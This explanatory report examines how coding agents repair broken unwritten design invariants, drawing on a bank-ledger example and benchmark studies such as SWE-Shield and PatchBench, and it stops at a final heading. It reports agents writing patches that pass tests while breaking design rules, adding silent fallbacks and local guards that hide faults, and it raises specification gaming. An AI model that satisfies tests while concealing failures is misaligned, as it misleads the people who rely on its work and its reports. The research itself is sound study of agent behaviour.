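# How coding agents treat unwritten design invariants: restoring them or working around them

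## What a tacit design invariant is and what can be done when one breaks

A design invariant is a condition that a program's design requires to be true, either always or at stated points, and that other code relies on. In banking software, for example, an account's stored balance should equal the sum of its entries. Programmers record some invariants in documents, types, tests or assertions (lines of code that stop the program when a condition is false). A tacit invariant appears in none of these and is found instead in developers' memories or old review discussions.

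When an invariant breaks, a programmer can restore it by changing the code that broke it, so that it holds again for all the code that relies on it. The programmer can also write a workaround, which lets some code keep working while the invariant stays broken. Coding agents, which are language models that read and edit a repository, run commands and decide their own next steps, now make more and more of these repairs. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites an estimate that 22% to 29% of active GitHub projects showed traces of agent use by early 2026.

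### Preconditions, class invariants and architectural rules

Much of the vocabulary comes from Bertrand Meyer, who designed the Eiffel programming language. His *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992) treats a call from one piece of code to another as a contract. The precondition is what the caller must ensure. In Meyer's routine for adding a child to a tree node, the precondition `new /= Void` requires the caller to pass a reference to an existing node. The postcondition is what the routine guarantees in return, here that the node has one more child than before. A class invariant must hold for every object of a class after any routine runs. In a binary tree, for example, the parent of a node's left child must be the node itself.

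An object must satisfy the invariant once it has been created, and every routine open to outside callers must preserve it, though a routine may break it temporarily while running. Meyer also treats a false precondition as a bug in the caller and a false postcondition as a bug in the routine, rather than as unusual but legitimate cases for the program to handle. So when an invariant turns out to be false, some particular piece of code made it false, and a programmer can look for that code.

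An architectural rule is a design invariant about structure, such as which parts of a system may import or call which others. Ghimire and Damian, who checked 184 such rules from open-source projects, give the example "the GUI must not import cmk/base". A program can test this kind of rule by reading the import statements in each file. Some studies use the broader term design constraint, which covers any project-specific rule that a change must respect, including conventions and error-handling policies.

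### Why many invariants stay unwritten

The best-known explanation comes from Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), which argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with its part of the world, and that the code and documentation are secondary. Naur calls this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person who has a theory can do the work and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

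Naur's main evidence is the case of a compiler that group A wrote and group B set out to extend to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the annotated source and a large amount of written design discussion, and could ask group A for advice. In several major cases it still proposed patches that ignored facilities already in the compiler's structure and would have ruined its simplicity. Members of group A spotted the problems at once and offered simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

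This is testimony rather than measurement. Group B neglected the facilities even though the documentation discussed them at length, so missing documentation does not explain its trouble. Naur concludes that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce correct outward behaviour. Some of these ways extend the theory of the program and others contradict it, and only someone who has the theory can tell which.

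Naur goes further and holds that no text could express the theory, because applying it depends on recognising similarities that no rule captures. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) concludes that, on this view, a model cannot learn the theory, so the programmer must keep it in mind. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues instead that because agents remember nothing between sessions, the theory has to be recorded outside minds, mainly in code. For invariants, the answer seems to lie between these views. The balance rule can be written in one line, but someone who knows the business has to decide whether a pending card payment counts as an entry under it, which is the sort of question Naur had in mind.

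Invariants also go unwritten because the people who know them seldom need to read them. Sometimes nobody has worked out the rule yet. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (Castle and Rubeck, 2026) describes experts who recognise a forbidden repair when they see one, before anyone has stated the rule it violates.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, give a clear case from a real codebase. They asked an agent to write a function that sets up a document-retrieval engine. The function also had to register its language-model callback with a shared router, because other stages of the pipeline look the callback up there. Neither the task description nor the function's interface mentioned this. The agent's version ran without error and failed every test. Without the registration, the other stages switch to a default model, report nothing and produce wrong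 results. Nothing in the agent's reasoning trace suggested that it had noticed a gap. (The same function also broke a second unwritten rule, about how to prepare text before indexing it.)

Jiang and colleagues also tried giving the agent the missing information. On their benchmark the agent solved 19.1% of tasks. Providing the source code of everything the solution depended on raised that by about a fifth, to roughly 23%, and adding the agent's own summaries of the project's conventions brought a relative gain of only 4.8%. The model was DeepSeek-V3.2, well behind the best of late 2026, so the results probably overstate today's gap. The router rule could also have been inferred from the repository, by following the link from the code that reads from the router.

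### How a coding agent works and how researchers judge it

OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs in a loop, which Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. A program sends the model a prompt containing the task. If the model replies with a request to use a tool, such as running a shell command, the program carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final message instead. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists a typical run for the instruction "fix the failing tests": run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Each session starts with a fresh context, apart from saved notes and any instruction file (a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md). Researchers usually judge agents on tasks in the format of SWE-bench, which pairs a real bug report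 with the repository it concerns. A patch must pass fail-to-pass tests, which check the requested fix, and pass-to-pass tests, which check that existing functions still work, as *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) explains for the multilingual edition. The score is the resolve rate, the percentage of tasks on which the patch passes every associated test (*Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, 2026). *Apodex 1.1* (2026) lists 92.2% for Claude Opus 5 on the 500-task Verified subset. Because the score depends only on these tests, *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) treats passing hidden tests as an operational outcome, not a complete measure of whether the agent resolved the issue.

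### The ledger: one broken invariant and three repairs

Suppose a bank's software stores, for each account, a list of entries and a balance. Keeping the balance as a separate number saves adding up the entries each time. Three functions matter here:

```python
def post_entry(account, amount):
    account.entries.append(amount)
    account.balance += amount

def can_pay(account, amount):          # the overdraft check
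    return account.balance >= amount

def statement_page(account):
    if account.balance != sum(account.entries):
        raise LedgerMismatch(account)
    return render(account.entries, account.balance)
```

An account receives +100 and then −30 through `post_entry()`, so the stored balance and the sum of the entries are both 70. Then a nightly import job adds a deposit of +50 with the line `account.entries.append(50)`. The entries now add up to 120, but the stored balance is still 70. When the customer opens the statement page, the page compares the two numbers and raises an error because they differ.

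The equality between balance and sum appears only in the comparison on that page. The tacit invariant is the rule that keeps them equal, which is that every entry passes through `post_entry()`. This rule isn't written down anywhere, and whoever wrote the import job presumably did not know it.

An agent now receives a report that the statement page crashes, along with a test that passes if the page loads. Any of three changes would make the test pass.

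(a) Make the import job call `post_entry(account, 50)`, and correct the stored balance of the damaged account to 120.

(b) Make the statement page add up the entries itself and show the result, without the comparison.

(c) Catch the error on the statement page and show the stored balance, 70.

| | Stored balance | Page shows | Payment of 80 | After another import, of +20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 120 | 120 | goes through | stored 140, sum 140 |
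| (b) | 70 | 120 | refused | stored 70, sum 140 |
| (c) | 70 | 70 | refused | stored 70, sum 140 |

All three changes pass the test, but only (a) restores the invariant. The other two are symptom-level fixes, which repair the place where a failure shows and leave its cause in place. Under (b), the customer sees 120 on the screen but cannot spend 80 of it. Under (c), the page and the overdraft check use the same wrong balance. Change (c) is also a silent fallback, code that replaces a failed or missing result with a substitute value and reports nothing. Both (b) and (c) disable the system's only alarm, so the next import widens the gap between the stored and true balances without raising an error. If the job had imported a withdrawal of 50 instead, the bank would lose rather than the customer. The stored balance would be 70 and the true balance 20, so the overdraft check would allow a payment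 of 60.

Change (a) needs to correct both the row and the import job. Correcting only the row would last until the next import, and correcting only the job would leave this customer's balance at 70. The job has probably damaged other accounts too. Correcting them requires knowing that the entries are the true record and the balance is a copy, which isn't recorded in the code. If the job had imported the same deposit twice, the sum of the entries would be wrong, and setting the balance to match would copy the error.

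Change (b) isn't wrong in itself either. In Meyer's nearly identical example, a bank account class computes its balance from lists of deposits and withdrawals, while a descendant class stores the balance and so needs an invariant to tie it to the lists. Running the original deposit routine on the descendant leaves the stored balance out of date, which Meyer calls "certain disaster". Computing and storing are both sound designs. A team could remove the invariant by deleting the stored balance and making every reader, including the overdraft check, add up the entries. Change (b) makes only one of the two readers do this, so the other still relies on the stored balance.

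Change (c) has a precedent in the same article, where Meyer cites a textbook's square-root routine that prints a message when given a negative number and then returns to its caller as if all were well. Meyer's rule is that code handling an exception must first put the data back into a consistent state and then either try again or report failure to the caller, but change (c) neither tries again nor reports failure.

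A test that imported 50 and then checked whether the account could pay 80 would have distinguished the three, but someone has to know the rule to write that test. Castle and Rubeck point out that two patches can produce the same expected output by different routes when the project's policy allows only one of them, so the output alone doesn't show which route a patch took. A checker, which is a program or model outside the agent that tests a change against stated rules, could flag any line that appends to `entries` outside `post_entry()`, but only once someone has stated that rule. How often agents break unstated rules has to be measured. The patch alone doesn't settle whether a change like (c) is specification gaming, which means meeting an objective as literally stated while missing its purpose.

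### When defensive code is right

A guard is added code that tests for a bad state before continuing, such as a null check. Many guards are good engineering, especially when the bad state comes from outside the program, because the program's invariants can't constrain what a person types into a web form. Meyer, who strongly objects to redundant checks, still gives an example of a routine that reads an integer from a user, catches the error if the input is something else, asks again up to five times, and then fails and informs its caller. The case for guards is even stronger when the sender may be hostile. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), an Internet Architecture Board document, requires software to ensure that invalid input never lets a sender read or change data that would otherwise be off limits.

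Networks are another such boundary, since they lose and delay messages even when the code at both ends is correct. AWS's *REL 5. How do you design interactions in a distributed system* recommends graceful degradation, which means designing a service to keep working when one of its components fails. For example, an online shop that cannot look up delivery times can still show its products without them.

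Emergencies also justify some defensive code. If the ledger error has taken down statements for thousands of customers on a Friday night, a team may reasonably catch it, show "balance under review" instead of a number, alert whoever is on call and record the import job as the cause to fix on Monday. Similarly, when a protocol needs a temporary workaround, Thomson and Schinazi ask for documentation of the workaround, the form the protocol should eventually take and a plan for removing the workaround.

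### Fail-fast against robustness

Engineers have long disagreed about what a program should do when it reaches a state that should not occur. James Shore argues in *Fail Fast* that it should fail immediately and visibly, because software that works around errors fails in mysterious ways later. Herb Sutter gives another reason in *GotW #97 Solution* (2021), a note on C++ assertions, where he writes that a failed assertion means at least part of the program's state is already corrupt. Meyer objects to redundant checks because each one adds code that can itself go wrong and so seems to need further checks.

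The opposing view is the robustness principle, "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept", which many engineers credit with much of the internet's success. Early specifications were ambiguous, and programs that refused everything unexpected could not have communicated with each other. Thomson and Schinazi keep two parts of the principle, resilience to software defects and to attack, but reject the idea that silently tolerating faulty input is always good practice, because the faults become requirements. For instance, some widely used web servers dropped a connection if the client's opening message ended with an empty extension field, so client software had to make sure its messages never ended that way.

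Strictness can also cause problems. The standard for BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange routes, once required a router to reset the whole session after one invalid update. Many deployments used a milder response, such as treating only the affected route as withdrawn, and a later standard adopted that practice with precise rules. The Board's approval of Thomson and Schinazi's document was broad but not unanimous, because some engineers doubted that its advice fits every situation.

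Fallbacks can also cause more damage than the failures they cover. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* recounts an outage at Amazon around 2001. The retail website showed delivery speeds from a cache on each web server, and if the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up. This took down the whole site and Amazon's fulfilment centres worldwide. Without the fallback, the site would only have stopped showing delivery speeds.

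Much of the dispute depends on who can change the faulty code. Thomson and Schinazi limit their advice to systems whose owners can update them, and where nobody can correct the other side, tolerating its faults may be the only option. That reason for tolerance mostly doesn't apply inside one repository. The import job and the statement page belong to the same bank, and a single commit can change both. Still, Meyer concedes that defensive programming may be the only reasonable approach where no assertions specify who is responsible for what, as with tacit invariants. A programmer or an agent that cannot tell whether the page or the import job is at fault therefore has some reason to add a check, and a check that raises an error serves that purpose at least as well as one that hides the problem.

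### Telling a justified guard from a workaround

Most cases can be sorted by asking three questions. Does the guard report what it found? Is it at a boundary, where data arrives from people or systems the team does not control? Has somebody fixed the cause, or at least recorded it with a plan to remove the guard?

Changes (b) and (c) fail on all three counts. The emergency version of the statement page is not at a boundary, but it alerts someone and identifies the import job as the cause, so it is acceptable as a stopgap as long as there is a real plan to remove it. The routine that asks a user for a number is at a boundary and reports its final failure. It can stay permanently because it guards against typing mistakes, which nobody can fix at the source.

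A report of a broken invariant has to reach someone who can act on it. AWS tracks how often its services retry failed requests and sets alarms for increases, since retries that always eventually succeed can hide a fault for months. Sending an error message to the sender is usually best, but Thomson and Schinazi note an exception for servers whose replies to floods of forged requests could be used in an attack. Those servers may have to discard bad messages silently, though the operator could still learn about the discards from a local count.

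The boundary question is the hardest to apply, because organisations draw boundaries inside their own code. If another team owns the import job, or if an agent has permission to edit only the statement page, the cause is out of reach for now. The best available fix is then a guard that raises an alert, along with a note to the job's owners.

A guard can also pass all three questions and still be dangerous. Amazon's fallback to the database guarded against the failure of a separate process. An alarm on it would not have prevented the outage, because the fallback had never run under full load. When a fallback is essential, AWS runs it in production as often as possible, so it behaves as predictably as the normal path.

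## Whether agents follow design rules that the code does not state

To measure how often agents break unstated rules, researchers need a record of those rules from a source other than the tests. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses code review, where experienced developers tell contributors what a project will not accept. Its benchmark, SWE-Shield, links 1,787 design constraints to 495 issues from six open-source projects. Two of the projects, the web framework Django and the algebra library SymPy, come from SWE-bench Verified. The other four (Ansible, Teleport, Flipt and Open Library) come from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set whose patches are about fifteen times as long on average. Language models extracted the constraints from old review discussions, and human annotators matched the relevant ones to each issue. In the main experiment, the agents saw only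 the issue and the repository.

### How SWE-Shield judges a patch

Each constraint describes a design problem, one or more acceptable ways to handle it, and when each one applies. For example, a project might require certain methods to pass exceptions up to their callers instead of handling them locally. Three language models compare the patch with the constraint and vote. The verdict is "satisfied" or "violated" if at least two of them agree on it, and "neutral" otherwise. Neutral is meant for constraints that don't apply, such as a rule about a function the patch never uses.

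A patch as a whole counts as satisfying the design if at least one constraint applies to it and it follows every one that does. It counts as a violation if it breaks any of them, and as neutral if none applies. This standard is strict because an issue has 3.6 constraints on average. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes the arithmetic behind such scores, in which the product of many numbers slightly below 1 falls towards zero. If an agent has an independent 80% chance of following each of three applicable constraints, it has only a 51% chance of following all three.

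To validate the models' vote, two developers judged a sample of 318 patches and agreed with the models in 80.8% of cases. At that rate, a person would reach a different verdict on roughly one patch in five. Yu and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.79, but 80.8% agreement on three labels could not produce a kappa that high, so the raw rate is the safer guide.

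### Passing the tests and following the rules

| Agent and model | Tests passed | Satisfied | Violated | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Verified part* | | | | |
| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | 70.3% | 32.6% | 43.4% | 24.0% |
| Sonar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.8% | 39.2% | 36.7% | 24.2% |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.0% | 42.8% | 36.2% | 21.0% |
| *Pro part* | | | | |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 41.5% | 39.9% | 18.6% |
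| SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | 18.2% | 40.7% | 43.1% | 16.2% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 30.4% | 39.1% | 41.1% | 19.8% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.7% | 50.2% | 37.2% | 12.7% |

These figures come from Yu and colleagues' table of results; in the text, they report a slightly higher maximum violation rate of 45.85%. On the Verified part, agents passed the tests on about three-quarters of issues, but at most 43% of their patches satisfied the design. Some of that gap comes from neutral patches, which aren't counted as satisfying the design because no rule applied to them. Excluding these, 43% to 57% of patches satisfied the design, depending on the agent.

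Passing the tests was almost useless as a sign that a patch followed the design. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Pro part, 53% of passing patches satisfied the design, compared with 48% of failing patches. Yu and colleagues measured the association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The highest value for any agent was 0.1157, and no agent's result was statistically significant at the 5% level. Errors by the judge would make a real association look weaker, but even if a fifth of the verdicts were wrong at random, the true value would be only about 0.2.

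Better models improved design compliance less than their test results suggest. Switching SWE-agent from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude Sonnet 4.5 tripled the pass rate but raised design satisfaction by 9 points. The four models on the Pro part violated 377 different constraints between them, and all four violated the same 35. Yu and colleagues interpret those 35 as a core of project-specific knowledge that general training does not supply. But that core is a small share of the total, and at least one model avoided violating each of the other 342, either by following the rule or by writing a patch that the rule did not apply to.

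One constraint that current agents keep missing is that Django's file-locking function should catch only `BlockingIOError`, which Python raises when another process already holds the lock. One agent's patch caught every `OSError`, a much wider class that includes permission failures, so a real fault could be mistaken for a lock held by another process.

### A fix that Django had already reverted

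The clearest case in the study is a Django bug. Django lets a developer restrict the options in a form's drop-down list. More than fifteen years ago, Wesseling reported in *limit_choices_to on a ForeignKey can render duplicate options in formfield* that an option could appear several times if the restriction involved a second database table. The database returns one row per match, so an item with two matches comes back twice. In a later report to Django, a warehouse linked to two branches appeared twice in the list, and saving the form crashed because code that expected one warehouse received two.

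The original patch in Django's *Ticket #11707* added a call to `.distinct()`, which tells the database to drop duplicate rows. A maintainer committed the patch and later reverted it because it caused errors with some custom field types. A database has to compare rows to find duplicates, and PostgreSQL could not compare values of its built-in type for geometric points. The patch broke the rule that this query must work whatever column types a developer's table contains. No test covered this rule. When a core developer asked where the test for the failure was, Wesseling replied that one was hard to write.

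The bug stayed open for about ten years after the revert. Reviewers then compared three solutions and chose `Exists()`. It checks only whether a match exists, so the query doesn't produce the duplicates that `distinct()` would have to remove afterward.

Yu and colleagues gave this issue to Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro. Its patch called `distinct()` and passed every test in the benchmark. They argue that Django would not have accepted the patch, which seems right because Django had already reverted the same approach once. The commit message for that revert gives the reason and cites the ticket number. This is a single case, chosen because it illustrates the problem well, so it doesn't show how often agents repeat a project's old mistakes.

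### Rules that reviewers might waive

Yu and colleagues took some of SWE-Shield's constraints from reviews of other changes and matched them to an issue by similarity of meaning. Annotators kept a constraint if its condition was likely to hold for the issue, but a maintainer might still have waived it for a small fix. Yu and colleagues found that some patches that developers had approved also broke relevant constraints, but they don't report the rate. Without it, we can't tell from a violation rate of 40% whether agents do worse than people, or by how much.

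Evidence from live projects is consistent with the benchmark results. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) cites a finding by Watanabe and colleagues that agents' pull requests (changes submitted for review) need substantial revision to meet project conventions.

Two studies from October 2026 check compliance without a model judge. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) turned 823 written policies from twelve projects into small checking programs and ran them on 500 tasks. The four models they tested, one of them released in July 2026, solved more than 80% of the tasks on average but broke 43.1% of the policies that applied. SWE-Shield reports a similar figure, but for patches rather than policies. Many of the policies also concern documentation, test style or commit messages rather than design invariants. Still, the result shows that low compliance is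 not only an artefact of model judges or of models from 2025.

In *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing tacit rules. They wrote automated checks for 160 norms across 121 tasks and recorded which norms each task description left out. Three inexpensive models followed 43% to 52% of the omitted norms. Agents met 25% to 34% of the norms about things like changelog entries, documentation and added tests, but 88% to 96% of those about runtime behaviour, public interfaces, compatibility and dependencies.

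The second group is much closer to what this report calls invariants, so the headline rates probably exaggerate how often agents break invariants. The comparison is imperfect because the second group includes norms stated in the task descriptions, which agents often satisfy just by writing the requested feature correctly. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

### Not knowing the rule

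An agent can break a rule because it does not know the rule, because it knows the rule but does not apply it, or because it tries to apply the rule and does it badly. Supplying the rule helps only in the first case. "Knowing" a rule here means only that the model has it in context or learned it in training.

An agent can learn little about one project's policies from training on other projects, so it has to look them up. Only 12 of the 823 policies that Dang and colleagues collected had a close counterpart in another project, and some projects contradict each other. For example, Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while the web framework Flask prohibits it. The prompt gave the agents the address of the policy documents and told them to consult these before starting, but they searched for the policies in only 28.9% of runs.

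Agents also fail to read code that their changes depend on. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built 7,400 small tasks from 115 repositories, such as completing a function, moving it to another file or running it. They listed the files an agent needed to inspect for each task, and a model checked the agent's log against the list. Reading failures occurred in 22% to 33% of code-generation runs, in up to 67.5% of file-management runs and in up to 98.5% of runs that executed or tested a function. The measure also counts reading more files than necessary, so these rates are upper limits on how often agents failed to read files they needed. Manual inspection confirmed that agents completed functions without opening the other files those functions relied on, and moved functions without finding the files that referred to them.

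The agent framework matters here as well as the model. When running or testing code, GPT-5 had reading failures in 51% of runs under smolagents and 97.5% under Agno.

Do and colleagues call these failures of action control rather than knowledge. When they added written rules to the prompt, including one to inspect the relevant files, the rate of reading failures fell from 52% to 39% in the smolagents framework but only from 60% to 56% in the OpenHands framework. Selecting a few rules and special-purpose tools for each task, including tools that trace references and dependencies, lowered the rate to 21% in smolagents and 44% in OpenHands. For tacit invariants, a failure of action control also leads to a lack of knowledge, because an agent that neglects the general advice to read what it depends on doesn't learn the specific rule it would have found in the unread file.

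Readers often can't tell from a patch alone whether its author knew the rule. He et al. describe a task in Tiktoken, a library that splits text into the units language models process. Its Rust encoder rejects text containing certain broken characters. The existing function catches that error, repairs the text and tries again, and a comment explains why. An agent using DeepSeek V4 Flash had to add a way to encode text in chunks. It kept the recovery step in the existing function, as the task explicitly required, but its new code called the encoder directly, without that step. The patch passed all 18 functional checks.

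The unstated rule was that every path to the encoder needs the recovery step, much as every ledger entry must go through `post_entry()`. The agent had kept the code from which a reader could infer this rule. It may not have inferred the rule, or it may have done so and still left the step out of the new code.

### Knowing the rule and not applying it

Yu and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate ignorance of the rules from other causes of violations. They gave each agent the constraints for its issue, along with the patch it had already written, and told it to revise the patch. Violations fell for every model, but at least 30% of each model's patches still violated the constraints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop, 6.35 points, from 37.15% of patches to 30.80%. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 39.92% to 35.27%.

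Supplying the rule therefore removed about a sixth of the violations in the best case. That is a low estimate of how much ignorance of the rule matters, for two reasons. The agents were revising finished patches, and they might have chosen a different design if they had known the rule from the start. The judge also made mistakes, so it would have reported some violations even if every patch had complied.

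The second objection has less force against Dang and colleagues, who used programs to check compliance. In one condition, they put all of a project's policies in a single local file and instructed the agent to read it. Compliance rose by 8.75% on average, but the agents still broke more than a third of the policies that applied. The pattern was similar when He and colleagues gave agents a set of norms extracted from the repository in advance. Compliance with norms missing from the task description rose from 43–52% to 50–61%. These agents chose which norms to read, so ignorance may again explain some of the remaining failures.

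All three experiments leave many violations that ignorance of the rules does not obviously explain. They do not show in how many of these the agent disregarded the rule and in how many it tried to follow the rule but failed.

### Applying the rule badly

In one of Yu and colleagues' revised patches, the agent tried but failed to follow a constraint to reuse existing `min` and `max` functions where they were available. The patch checked for these functions but did not make them the first choice, so in some cases it still ran its own reimplementation. A reviewer would see that the agent had understood the constraint but would still send the patch back.

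Revising for the sake of the design also damaged working code. Every model except GPT-5 passed fewer tests after the revision, and GPT-5 passed slightly more. Agents can struggle to carry out a correction even when they are told how. *OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a faulty patch and a review explaining how to fix it. The best success rates were 67.9% in Python, 44.3% in Java and 22.7% in C++. A model wrote the reviews, and they concerned functional faults, so the results apply to corrections in general and not to design rules in particular.

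Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint Decay*, measured what following a rule costs when the prompt states it outright. Agents had to write, from nothing, the server for a small publishing site with articles, comments and user profiles. The simplest prompt specified the 19 addresses the server must answer and the web framework to use. Harder versions added up to three constraints:

- an architecture of four layers, in which each layer may depend only on the one below it;
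- a particular database, either SQLite or PostgreSQL;
- a particular object-relational mapper, which is a library that lets code treat database rows as objects.

The 80 tasks covered eight frameworks, with ten combinations of constraints for each, and all used the same 291 test assertions. For the stronger pairings of agent and model, the share of assertions passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points between the versions with the fewest constraints and those with the most. Qwen3-Coder-Next in OpenHands fell from 73.0% to 27.6%, and MiniMax-M2.5, also in OpenHands, fell from 95.6% to 78.6%.

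The agents mostly obeyed the architectural rules. A run that broke a stated constraint scored zero, but removing that penalty changed no pairing's score by more than 2.7 points. The agents built the layers and used the right database, then wrote queries that returned wrong results or crashed. The study therefore shows agents applying rules badly much more than ignoring them.

Some of the fall probably has little to do with following design rules. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19.3 points and requiring SQLite lowered them by 14.3, but a server that stores its data in a database is also a bigger program than one that can keep everything in memory. The layering requirement is closer to a pure architectural rule, and it lowered scores by 9.1 points. Requiring a mapper lowered them by less than 2.

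In this study, agents did worse with frameworks that depend heavily on conventions that a program's own code does not state. They scored an average of 49% with Flask, which is small and explicit, compared with 25% with Django and 24% with FastAPI. Hono is an exception. It is about as explicit as the frameworks with the best scores but came last at 19%, possibly because it needs an extra adapter to run in the test environment.

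Dente and colleagues also tested agents on 20 tasks in existing codebases. They removed a feature, such as comments, from a working server and asked agents to put it back. The server already had layers, PostgreSQL and a mapper, but the prompt did not mention this architecture, so the agents had to infer it from the remaining code. Only GPT-5.2 passed the full test suite more than half the time, at 55% in its better setup. These tasks had no version without the architecture, so the result does not show how much of the difficulty came from inferring its rules and how much came from writing the feature.

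## Repairing where the failure shows instead of where it starts

To restore a broken invariant, an agent has to find the code that broke it, and error reports often point somewhere else. A typical crash report includes a stack trace, which lists the function that raised the error, the function that called it, and so on back to the start of the program. Functions that have already returned are not listed. If one of them left bad data behind, the crash comes later, in whichever function uses the data. In the ledger example, the import job finished before the customer opened the statement page, so the trace would name `statement_page()` and not the job.

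### From an error report to an edit

When a bug report contains a stack trace, an agent's usual loop of reading, editing and testing goes like this:

1. The agent takes function names, file names and the error message from the report.
2. It searches the repository for them and reads the code it finds.
3. It writes a short script that reproduces the failure.
4. It edits the code.
5. It reruns the script and the existing tests, and submits the patch if the failure has gone.

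Each step can keep the agent near the crash. The agent takes its search terms from the trace, so it first reads the files where the failure appeared. Its script reproduces the symptom, and it treats the symptom's disappearance as success. It can therefore finish the task without tracing the bad value to its source. The bug report may also contain a guess at the cause. In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 243 failed attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and found that the models tended to anchor on such guesses.

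### A compiler bug that crashed the virtual machine

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through CVE-2022-1276, a vulnerability in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. mruby's compiler translates source code into bytecode, which a virtual machine executes. If a call has 14 arguments or fewer, the compiler puts them directly into registers, the slots that the virtual machine reads. If it has 15 or more, the compiler packs them into an array and puts the array in a single register. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to decide whether to look for separate arguments or an array, so it depends on the invariant that the compiler always packs 15 or more.

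The compiler broke this rule for some assignments, such as those that replace part of a string. In these, a keyword argument and the assigned value take up two slots, so 13 ordinary arguments bring the total to 15. The compiler calculated the correct threshold of 13, but a later line used a fixed 14, so the 13 arguments were left unpacked. The virtual machine found a count of 15, treated the first argument as the address of an array, and read memory outside the permitted range. AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects bad memory accesses, reported the crash in the virtual machine. The compiler had already finished running, so the stack trace did not show the faulty function.

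mruby's developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent added a type check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, to confirm that the first argument was an array before reading it as one. This stopped the reported crash, but several routines in the virtual machine read arguments, and the agent had guarded only one. A similar assignment to part of an array still read bad memory.

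The check also can't tell whether the compiler packed the array or the programmer passed it as the first argument. If the programmer passed it, the check succeeds, and the virtual machine unpacks the array as though it were the whole argument list. The method then computes its answer from the wrong values, and the program no longer reports an error for those inputs.

### How often agents patch the crash site

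The mruby bug comes from SEC-bench, a set of 300 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. A patch passes if it stops one known crashing input. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks, and 81% of its patches edited a function on the crash stack. In 92 tasks the developers fixed the bug outside the stack, but 64% of the agent's patches for those tasks still edited a function on it.

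Looking at the stack first is reasonable, since the developers' fix touched it in the other 208 tasks. The two percentages imply that the agent edited stack functions in nearly 90% of those. It left the stack more often when the cause lay elsewhere, but still in a minority of cases. An edit on the stack doesn't prove that a patch is bad, because a bug can have more than one correct fix. Judging the patch requires testing what the patched program does.

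PatchBench has 213 tasks from 32 projects, and in every task the original fix was in code that does not appear on the crash stack. Shen and colleagues moved each bug into a newer version of its project and changed the surrounding code, because about a quarter of agents' patches on SEC-bench closely resembled the developers' patches, which suggests that the models had memorised them. They also repaired each program by hand so that they had a correct version for comparison.

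They then tested each agent's patch in two ways. The security check used the original crashing input and others that triggered the same bug, which they found by automatically varying inputs. The behaviour check used harmless inputs and the project's own tests, and compared the program's output with that of the hand-repaired version. A patch solved the task only if it passed both. The top three agents scored as follows:

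| Agent and model | Original crash stopped | Security check | Behaviour check | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |

Testing only the original input overstated success by a factor of 1.83 across all 11 agents tested. It also ranked the agents badly. GPT-5 in OpenHands stopped more of the original crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash in the same framework (96.2% versus 77.9%) but solved fewer of the tasks (42.3% versus 44.1%).

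Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check, and 41 of them added an incomplete local check near the reported location, much like the one in mruby. Claude Code did the same in 47 of its 87 such patches. Other patches stopped every crash but changed what the program did. In assimp, a library for loading 3D models, a loop skipped some faces of a model without advancing its counter, which caused an overflow. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which stopped the overflow, but the function now returned a model with a different layout and number of faces.

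Money was not the main obstacle. Raising the limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's solve rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

A comparison with one reference version could reject patches that are correct but different. To check for this, Shen and colleagues reviewed the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison, and found that none fixed the vulnerability. They also found that about 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check left part of the cause in place, so Codex's true solve rate is probably closer to 55%. All these rates apply to bugs chosen because the cause is far from the crash, and agents would do better on an ordinary mixture of bugs.

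### Small bugs that nineteen agents failed to fix

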